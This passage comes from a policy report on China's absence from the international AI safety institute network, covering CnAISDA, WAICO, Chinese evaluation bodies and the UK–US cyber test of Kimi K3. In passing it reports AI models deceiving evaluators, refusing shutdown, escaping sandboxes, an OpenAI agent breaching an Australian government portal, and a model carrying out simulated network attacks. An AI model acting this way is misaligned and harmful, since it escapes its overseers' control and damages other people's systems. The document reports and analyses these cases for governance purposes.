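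The politics in Washington were also unfavourable. In a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, said the Chinese Communist Party must not be allowed to "write the rules of the road". A day earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for human-level AI. On the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1, which works through problems at length before answering.

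Schumer's remark was about influence rather than leaks. A country that helps write common test methods may shape what other governments expect of AI companies, even if it never learns any secrets. CSIS welcomed the Network for much the same reason, as a way to extend American leadership. It noted that the European Union's AI Office, also a member of the Network, was about to write detailed rules for advanced models, nearly all of which came from American companies. (Microsoft, one of those companies, helped pay for the CSIS report.) China would have been an awkward addition to a forum that some supporters valued as a way to advance American interests.

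All this evidence is circumstantial. Schumer did not issue the invitations, and Raimondo, whose department co-hosted the meeting with the State Department, spoke publicly about shared risks. The Associated Press article *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) described the gathering as one of "U.S. allies", but this was the reporters' description, and it is imprecise, since Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States.

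Secrecy is also a weaker reason for excluding China from the whole Network than from certain tests, because members already handle their most sensitive information in smaller groups. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, they promised to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. France, Japan and Kenya belong to the Network but not to the alliance, so Network membership has never given a country access to all of the other members' information.

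Still, CnAISDA's creation did not reduce concerns about security and influence, and later events have probably increased them. DigiChina predicted in February 2025 that opposition to Chinese participation would persist, especially after DeepSeek's newest models. In September 2026, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, warned that a Chinese institute with close ties to state security had funded research by British academics, some of it on AI. More than 100 academics had contributed to the institute's projects, many of them in good faith, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*. Beijing has called earlier accusations of this kind fabrications. A British official who proposed inviting Chinese researchers into the Network would now face questions about MI5's warning.

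### Washington's turn to standards and competition

The second Trump administration added further reasons for China's absence. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed American body, CAISI, the job of writing security guidelines for AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Its mandate also includes assessing foreign models, so Chinese membership would have CAISI working with representatives of a country whose models it assesses. CAISI might also worry that sharing its methods would help Chinese developers prepare for its tests.

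CAISI openly treats the Network as a place to compete. In its February 2026 notice, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of CAISI's participation and says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The notice does not name China, but these aims suggest little openness to Chinese membership.

This helps to explain why CnAISDA's launch made no difference. By the time anyone could have considered a Chinese application, the largest member had begun to describe the Network partly as a way to limit the influence of governments like China's. This cannot explain China's absence from the 2024 list, which a different administration wrote.

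American policy outside the Network has moved in the same direction. On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative to secure AI supply chains. They promised to protect sensitive technologies from "hostile actors", as Tseng reported for *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. Six of the ten belong to the Network: Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The same day, the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, issued a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

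American testing of AI models has also moved closer to the security services. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their strongest models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead this work, while NIST is only consulted, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). CAISI has its own testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the two arrangements would connect. If they do, the government may become more cautious about what CAISI shares with any foreign partner.

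The official talks of autumn 2026 complicate this explanation. The US administration agreed to them and proposed exchanging best practices for testing models, so rivalry has evidently not ruled out technical contact with China. The administration may prefer to deal with China directly, where it can choose the subjects and stop when it likes, without involving the network's nine other members.

The attitudes of individual officials do not reliably explain China's absence from the Network either. Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent, who leads the talks, has been more hawkish, according to KJZZ.

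If the members still act by consensus or by opting in, one determined member could probably block China's admission, even with Britain as coordinator. But there is no public evidence that Britain or any other member has proposed admitting China, so the United States may never have had to refuse.

### China's objection to exclusive groups

Chinese officials want countries to govern AI through the United Nations, and a network of ten selected members does not fit that approach well. In July 2026 Shen Jian, a Chinese envoy in Geneva, said his country supported governing AI "within the UN framework", which should ensure equal participation for all countries, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). China has also won broad support at the UN, where more than 140 countries backed a resolution it led in 2024 on helping poorer countries to develop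 AI.

China's objection to exclusive groups is more pointed. Asked about the Pax Silica declaration on 16 November 2026, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". Earlier that year, 16 Chinese scientific societies declared that they opposed "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'", according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. A leading international AI conference had recently barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list, and several Chinese scientific groups had announced boycotts in response.

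Mao was speaking about supply chains and Shen about training and technology for developing countries. Neither mentioned the Network, so neither can be quoted as rejecting it. The clearest Chinese argument about the Network itself is in *Can't leave China out of AI*, which two academics, Li and Li (2024), wrote for a think tank run by the state-owned *China Daily*. They attributed China's absence to its intention to distance itself from Western efforts to set the rules, rather than to indifference to safety. But they also wrote that China "must not be excluded" from setting global norms for AI. They may have thought both that China disliked the Network and that its members should have been more welcoming, but only the first would make China's absence a choice.

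China's behaviour also counts against the idea that it stayed out on principle. It accepted Britain's invitation to Bletchley even though Britain planned to exclude it from part of the summit. Elmgren and Guest saw "a clear preference for maintaining a seat at the table" of small, Western-led initiatives, despite China's frequent calls for the United Nations to lead. The Chinese government also approved CnAISDA, whose launch event, website and English name were plainly meant for foreigners, and it would hardly have done so if it had no interest in such groups.

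China's preference for the United Nations may keep it out of the network indirectly, by making it awkward to ask to join. A public application would mean seeking admission, on other countries' terms, to the kind of group that Chinese officials criticise, and a refusal would be worse. The members do not have to state any objection unless China applies. Both sides can therefore wait, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the members quietly refused China or China never asked.

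China may also have less reason to apply than it did in 2024. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Tanner and colleagues describe it only briefly, but its purpose overlaps with the Network's central work. Later that month, 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO, the intergovernmental AI body that China had proposed. The explanation that China is keeping its distance from Western-led groups was weak in 2024, when China had few alternatives to offer, but it becomes more plausible as China builds them.

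## What has China built of its own?

China has a coalition for talks with foreign AI safety institutes (CnAISDA), several institutions that test models, and an intergovernmental organisation (WAICO) whose members are mostly developing countries. Unlike Britain and the United States, it has no single body that both tests the most advanced models and represents the government. CnAISDA claims to represent China but has no testers of its own. Among the institutions that test models, the closest to the government is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank.

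### The coalition and its members

Eight institutions launched CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025. Two are universities: Tsinghua and Peking. Two are research organisations under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The others are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Tsinghua is at the centre of the coalition.

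CCID is a surprising member of CnAISDA because it has done little work on AI. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and says it provides testing services for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may represent the interests of industrial development among members more concerned with safety. Its military work would give a foreign security service a reason to object to CnAISDA.

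The municipal safety institutes in Beijing and Shanghai had hoped to become the national institute, but they are not members of CnAISDA, as DigiChina noted when CnAISDA launched. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing institute, is one of CnAISDA's experts, though through his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

CnAISDA's three best-known figures all work at Tsinghua. Andrew Yao gives it scientific standing. He warned at a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, became CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although its website did not list her in mid-2025.

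Fu used a newspaper article about the launch to defend open-source AI, which many Chinese companies produce and which is one of China's main commercial interests. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency also makes problems easier to detect. Yoshua Bengio, who shares her concern about extreme risks and has signed several of the same IDAIS statements, disagrees with her on this. He has warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe.

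#### Who stands behind it

Fu said that CnAISDA was established with government support. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by the researchers who wrote the Carnegie study, reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. The researchers still considered the relationship ambiguous. Support from the planning agency would be valuable, but other bodies, including the cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry, write many of the rules that AI companies must follow.

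CnAISDA's name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and Chinese officials have often used it for public order and control of information. CnAISDA's members and a British tester may therefore agree that a model should be "safe" but have different tests in mind.

The text that CnAISDA presented in Paris is fairly close to what Western safety researchers want. CnAISDA's founders proposed making the United Nations the central platform for discussing AI risks, with the world's AI safety institutes sharing good practice alongside it. They also wanted countries to have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version calls only for early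 warnings. The English wording is more demanding because a threshold must be set in advance, and people can later check whether a model has crossed it.

### How it compares with other institutes

By mid-2025 UK AISI had more than 100 full-time staff, while CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website existed only in English. AI Frontiers described CnAISDA in much the same way that October.

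CnAISDA also has a different job from UK AISI and CAISI, which test models and do their own research. It mainly speaks to foreign institutes on China's behalf. Singer and colleagues thought this arrangement suited the government, which could join the international discussion without imposing binding safety requirements on Chinese developers or choosing a winner among rival institutions.

Canada and France are closer comparisons because they also built their institutes from several existing organisations. Both belong to the Network, so a coalition can be a member. But CnAISDA lacks a clear link to a government department. Canada's innovation ministry, for example, publishes the Canadian institute's guidance under the ministry's name.

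In one respect, CnAISDA's stated purpose is closer to the original British idea than the French institute's is. France did not raise the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control when it announced its institute in January 2025, but CnAISDA's founders did a few weeks later. If the Network chose members by the risks they say they care about, CnAISDA would be a strong candidate.

CAISI and CnAISDA differ more in their access to unreleased models. CAISI has no general legal power to demand access, but it has testing agreements with five leading American developers. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has such an agreement with DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese company. This matters less than it would in the United States, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and anyone can test them after release. But those tests come too late to prevent the release of a dangerous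 model.

### What has CnAISDA done since mid-2025?

CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it hosted well-attended panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed how countries might verify each other's AI safety claims and what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. AI Frontiers suggested that many people in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time.

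In December 2024, an industry alliance connected with CAICT published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments closely resembled those that companies had made at the Seoul summit. In July 2025, companies repeated them under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more about international cooperation and frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not join this second round.

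Companies have a poor record of keeping promises like these. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. CnAISDA has no evident way to make companies keep their promises.

A year later, the coalition's discussions had become more technical. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed-door evening meeting on testing, standards and critical infrastructure, which more than 70 people attended. They included science officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from four Network members (Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea), according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

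Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating frontier model evaluation. He named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model", a scale normally used to rate how well developed an organisation's practices are. The participants then discussed mutual recognition of standards, under which countries would accept each other's, and what role AI safety institutes should have.

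These are close to the Network's own subjects. The organisers said that CnAISDA would continue to represent China in exchanges with foreign institutes and would advance research on evaluation. But the notice gives no results from a test by CnAISDA itself, and the work presented at the meeting came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA seems to have become a more useful place to meet Chinese testers, but it does not seem to have started doing tests of its own.

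### Who tests Chinese models?

Before CnAISDA existed, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for Chinese institutions that did work similar to that of the British and American institutes. Its paper *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommended different partners for different subjects, with CAICT first for evaluations and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research.

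CAICT tests models through its Fangsheng platform. The tests described in the IAPS study cover topics including gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". Part of one benchmark apparently checks a model's answers for "appeals for rights", which IAPS connected with the fear that AI could take over. A CAICT report about the platform had cited Geoffrey Hinton on that danger. CAICT also has a leading role in the industry alliance that issued the 2024 commitments, so it probably has more influence over companies than a university laboratory would.

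The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest on technical grounds. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform with hundreds of benchmarks for language models and models that also handle images. One of its safety benchmarks, SALAD-Bench, covers toxic content, manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The laboratory also trains large models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, argues that this gives the laboratory expertise that outside testers cannot easily acquire, such as an understanding of how safety training changes a model's other abilities or how test questions leak into training data.

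In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing frontier risks, then used it to analyse Chinese and foreign models. Until then, Chinese evaluators had done little on strategic deception, on AI systems that carry out research by themselves, or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluations were converging with British and American ones in subjects and methods. Shared software removes one source of disagreement, but results may still not be comparable because prompts and scoring rules can differ.

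BAAI also evaluates models, and has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Zeng Yi's municipal institute in Beijing has developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that extends to the autonomy of AI agents and to catastrophic risks. Triolo thinks institutions in Shanghai build most of the testing infrastructure, while those in Beijing decide which risks matter and what the standards should be.

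#### Skill without authority

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's main weakness is that it competes with the companies whose models it might evaluate. It develops models, receives government support and has commercial interests. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally require Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other developer to submit a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. CAISI also depends on companies' cooperation, as its agreements show, but it has no models to sell. A Chinese developer therefore has more reason to worry about giving an unreleased model to the Shanghai laboratory than an American developer has about giving one to CAISI.

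The quality of Chinese testing is hard to assess from outside the country. Singer and colleagues found that tests ranged from checking for outputs that might harm China's image to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, and that it was sometimes unclear what the tests involved. A foreign institute would need to see the methods before it could rely on Chinese test results.

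People who attended the July 2026 Shanghai conference disagreed about how much Chinese developers care about safety. Triolo saw a fast-growing community that foreigners should now take seriously. He thinks asking where China's AI safety institute is has been the wrong question, because Beijing often spreads work on strategic technologies across overlapping institutions, as it has done with semiconductors. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same publication, reported that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as compliance with rules and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities.

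These accounts are compatible if the institutes have moved faster than the companies. Graylin himself noted growing interest in loss of control at some safety institutions. Several of his contacts said American chip restrictions had left laboratories with less computing power for tests. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for people who want the chips, and a developer with more computing power could spend it on training instead.

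### What the rules require

Chinese developers face binding safety rules. Since 2023, providers of generative AI have had to carry out security assessments, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. A Chinese company can therefore face strict checks on its chatbot's political content and much looser ones on whether the chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

The AI Safety Governance Framework sets out the government's broader view of AI risk. The standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Like the 2024 and 2025 versions, it classifies risks and sets out technical and managerial measures against them.

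TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three groups: inherent risks from the technology itself, application risks from its use, and secondary risks from its wider effects on society. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, but the framework also calls innovation and development the first priority.

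The biggest changes concern AI agents and robots, which now have their own entries among the application risks. An appendix on agents recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, having a person approve its high-risk actions, and having the operator withdraw its credentials when the agent is taken out of service. The framework also covers models that have deceived evaluators or refused orders to shut down, according to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026).

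Some parts would be harder for the Network's members to accept. OhmyNews points out that the document counts supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls among AI's inherent risks, and that it also lists threats to the state's ideological security. Its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. British testers could probably work with the appendix on agents, but they would be unlikely to agree that American chip controls are the same kind of safety hazard.

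#### From guidance to binding standards

The framework appears to be voluntary guidance for developers. Liza Mark, a lawyer who reviewed the first version, called it non-binding in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024). An Indian news agency report on the third version, published by ETV Bharat as *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), also refers to recommendations.

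Guidance from TC260 still matters because the committee also writes standards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer treated version 2.0 of the framework as a roadmap for future standards and saw growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The framework may therefore indicate what Chinese companies will have to do in a few years.

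But concerns about extreme risks can disappear when guidance becomes rules. An early draft of TC260's technical standard for testing generative AI mentioned long-term dangers such as deceptive AI and biological weapons. IAPS found that the committee left these dangers out of the first draft of a more authoritative national version.

The mandatory standard on AI agents will be a good test of whether this has changed. China had begun drafting it by September 2026, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article carried by The Standard. Concordia AI's Brian Tse said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Three government bodies had already named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents in a policy they issued in May. They told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and recovering from it,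 and gave users the final say over an agent's decisions.

Officials have also become more specific about their concerns. Wang Lihong of the cyberspace regulator warned on 1 September about frontier models that break out of sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, and attack real systems. Graylin had reported after the July conference that Chinese regulators were still mainly concerned with controlling information. Wang's warning and the new framework suggest that this was already changing, at least in what officials say and publish.

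According to The Standard, the emerging Chinese system relies on obligations on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. If the agent standard requires outside tests for loss of control, institutions such as CAICT could gain the authority they now seem to lack. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an approach Anthropic has advocated.

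### WAICO

Unlike CnAISDA, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has governments as its members. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

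Twelve of the original signatories were Asian countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Malaysia, and ten were African, including South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya. Brazil, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed, but none of the major Western democracies did, as the newsletter aicentral (2026) noted in *China Plants The Flag*. Kenya also belongs to the Network, so its government evidently saw no conflict between the two.

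#### What the organisation is for

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to everyone, to expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and to address AI's risks together. WAICO's activities must be civilian, and its functions include matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, training people, supporting open-source development, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the text article by article.

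WAICO's listed functions do not include testing AI models for safety. The closest is its work on standards and best practices, which could come to include standards for evaluation. The agreement also allows WAICO's Council to set up subsidiary bodies, so the members could create a specialised one for testing. For now, WAICO mainly offers developing countries help in obtaining and using AI, which the Network does not offer. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years.

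Graylin thinks China wants WAICO to be a rival institution that China can use to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN produces anything binding. In practice, he expects WAICO to complement the UN's work, since its programme of training and access to computing closely resembles a fund that Guterres has proposed. The agreement supports his view of what WAICO will do, but its list of functions reveals little about China's intentions, and WAICO has yet to publish a programme of work that would help to settle the matter.

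#### Growth and ratification

WAICO grew quickly after the ceremony. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The South China Morning Post reported that the total had reached 38 by mid-August.

Countries that sign the agreement must also ratify it to be legally bound. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 signatories to ratify, according to EconoTimes's *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it needs two more.

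Magliveras warns that if WAICO started with only three members, two would form a quorum, and one could carry a decision if the other abstained. He also doubts that the organisation would have much of a future if few of the remaining signatories ratified. It is just as possible that many countries will join, since any country can apply and the agreement sets no entry criteria. Unlike the Network, WAICO has written rules on joining, voting, paying and leaving.

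Chinese diplomats have emphasized this openness. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the *People's Daily* that China would welcome the United States as a member of Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The invitation carried little risk for China because there was almost no chance that Washington would accept.

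#### Washington's draft letter

The American government was by then considering how to keep its partners out of WAICO. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunities in June. The draft warned that countries could not combine a commitment to Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that countries that also joined China's framework would be shut out, according to The Indian Express's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*.

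The draft was undated and named neither China nor WAICO. It was still unsent in mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), and the State Department would not comment on it. It shows what some American officials wanted to tell their partners, but it does not establish that this was settled policy.

Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew of that had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It has large reserves of critical minerals, so each side has reason to want it as a member. China's embassy in Washington said that politicising trade and technology would "stifle global AI advances".

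The draft concerned Pax Silica, not the Network, and the reported text would not prevent Kenya from staying in both the Network and WAICO. But six of the Network's ten members, including the United States and Britain, were among the seven founders of Pax Silica in December 2025, according to ChinaTechNews. A government that accepted the letter's reasoning would find it awkward to then propose China as a Network member.

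### Which body could fill a member's seat?

WAICO could not take China's place in the Network because it is an organisation of many governments, one of which already has its own seat, and its functions do not include testing.

Among the Chinese institutions, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most to offer on the methods the Network discusses, but it would be a poor representative because it also develops models. Other members would be sharing testing methods with an organisation that trains models to do well on tests. BAAI has a similar conflict of interest, and in March 2025 the United States also put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports and technology transfers to listed organisations. The listing does not forbid ordinary conversation, but how it applies to technical work on AI is unclear, and many Americans would probably avoid BAAI to be safe. BAAI's membership in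 CnAISDA also creates a difficulty for CnAISDA as a whole.

CAICT best matches the Network's description of its members. It is part of a ministry, tests models, has influence with companies and helps to write standards. Its tests have covered a good deal of content control, which other members would not want to adopt, but they would not have to. It is harder to say whether CAICT could speak for the cyberspace regulator, which oversees many of China's AI rules and belongs to a different part of the government.

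CnAISDA claims to represent China, an official has confirmed its government backing, and foreign institutes already know its leading figures. It has no testers of its own, but it includes CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and could bring theirs to a joint exercise. These strengths make it the most likely Chinese candidate, with CAICT doing most of the technical work. To be a credible member, it would need the Chinese government to state in writing which department is responsible for its promises and which of its institutions may receive confidential material.

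## What is lost by China's absence?

The Network's members lose less from China's absence than one might expect, because the Network provides little of what they would most want from China. They might hope for comparable test results, early warning about new models, incident reports, agreed methods and some influence on Chinese developers. Chinese membership would probably help most with comparable results and a little with methods. It would not by itself give anyone early access to Chinese models, or give foreign governments any power over the companies that make them.

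In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested a leading Chinese model without visible Chinese involvement. Their test is a good guide to how much outsiders can learn on their own.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. People could use the model online at once, but only Moonshot could run or modify it until the weights were published, which the company did not plan to do before 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint test on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes therefore seem to have tested Kimi K3 in the week after its release, before the weights were due.

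They have not said whether Moonshot cooperated, but they would not have needed its help, since the model was already on sale. UK AISI had announced that month that it would test Kimi K3 once the weights were public, which suggests it had no special access beforehand.

The institutes gave Kimi K3 two kinds of hacking task. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser and gives credit for each stage on the way to a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 earned all its points for partial progress and did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best American models achieved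 it on an average of 20.

The other task was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. Real networks would often be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

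Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. This probably did little to distort the comparison, since Kimi K3 had not refused. A more serious limitation is that the institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone but used more tests for the other models. They attributed the narrow choice of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" and did not elaborate. One possible reason is that testing a model on someone else's server means sending the test questions to that server, and UK AISI would not want to reveal its private ones.

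#### What open weights reveal

When a model's weights are published, testers can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the questions or change the model between runs. They can also remove its safeguards, train it further to see how much more dangerous it becomes, and examine its internal workings.

UK AISI had already tested two other Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, without using the developers' own services. It reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again. UK AISI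 also estimated that a long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the older American models used for comparison.

Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but as of 25 November UK AISI's blog did not list the fuller test the institute had planned. Open weights make a thorough examination possible, but an institute still needs the staff and time to do it while developers keep releasing new models.

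#### What only insiders could add

Testers cannot easily tell from a model's weights why it is weak at something. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain Kimi K3's poor hacking scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so answers copied from its models would contain little advanced hacking material.

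This is the outlet's interpretation, which the institutes did not endorse. But the cause of the gap matters for predicting how capable the next model will be. If Kimi K3 mainly lacked examples of hacking, Moonshot could close much of the gap by adding some to its training data. If the model is less capable in general, catching up would probably take longer. Moonshot's records could help show which explanation is right.

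Moonshot would also know how its unreleased models perform, what its internal tests found, and whether customers have tried to use Kimi K3 for attacks. A Chinese institute could have passed on some of this only if Moonshot or a regulator had shared it with the institute. CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory might still have had useful test results of their own, or known better how to get the best performance from the model.

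### Would membership make up for the losses?

#### Early warning

If Kimi K3 had matched the best American models at hacking, the institutes would have had four days after their results to persuade Moonshot not to publish the weights. Nobody could have recalled the weights once they were published. A test before release, or even a few weeks' notice, would have given the institutes more time to raise the alarm.

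Membership of the Network does not give a government access to unreleased models. Before the first meeting, Adan and colleagues advised the members against trying to arrange such access through the Network. They thought the information was too sensitive to distribute widely, perhaps even among the core members, and that companies would want to choose whom they dealt with. They also pointed out that the Network could not make anyone comply. Companies probably shared their models with the American and British governments partly because they were based in those countries, where the governments could more easily put pressure on them. By the same reasoning, the Chinese government is the one most likely to get an unreleased model from Moonshot, and it would not have to share the model with anyone else.

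A Chinese member could at least have given the British testers a contact in China. In July 2026 the American and Chinese governments had not yet agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents. A colleague at a Chinese institute who already knew the testers might have taken a worrying result to Moonshot or its regulator within a day. We cannot know whether either would have listened, but the lack of such a contact is a loss, and a modest form of membership could fix it.

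#### Comparable results

Chinese membership would make the most direct difference to joint testing. The Network's members have run exercises in which several institutes carry out the same tests and compare their findings. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one such exercise on AI agents, which Britain, Singapore and Japan led and which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

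Such exercises are useful because written instructions leave room for choice. The best-practice guide from the Network (whose new name is abbreviated NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends always scoring models' answers in the same way. But it allows testers to vary the prompts to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

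Suppose a Shanghai team that knew Kimi K3 well wrote better prompts and got 45 per cent on ExploitBench, where British and American testers got 32. A minister comparing the results would not know whether the Chinese team had drawn out more of the model's ability or scored it more generously. The two teams could find out by exchanging their prompts and records. Network members already have a routine for this, but Chinese testers have to arrange each exchange separately.

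The political benefit could be greater than the technical one. CAISI assesses Chinese models for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, so Chinese officials can easily dismiss its findings. They would find it harder to dismiss a result their own institute had helped produce. American officials would have more reason to trust a reassuring Chinese result if they had seen how the testers got it.

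#### Incident reports

The Network has done little visible work on incidents, although its founding statement mentioned monitoring them. An OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government data portal in June 2026, but the Australian authorities disclosed the breach only in September. Australia and the United States are both members, but there is no public sign that the Network helped report or investigate it.

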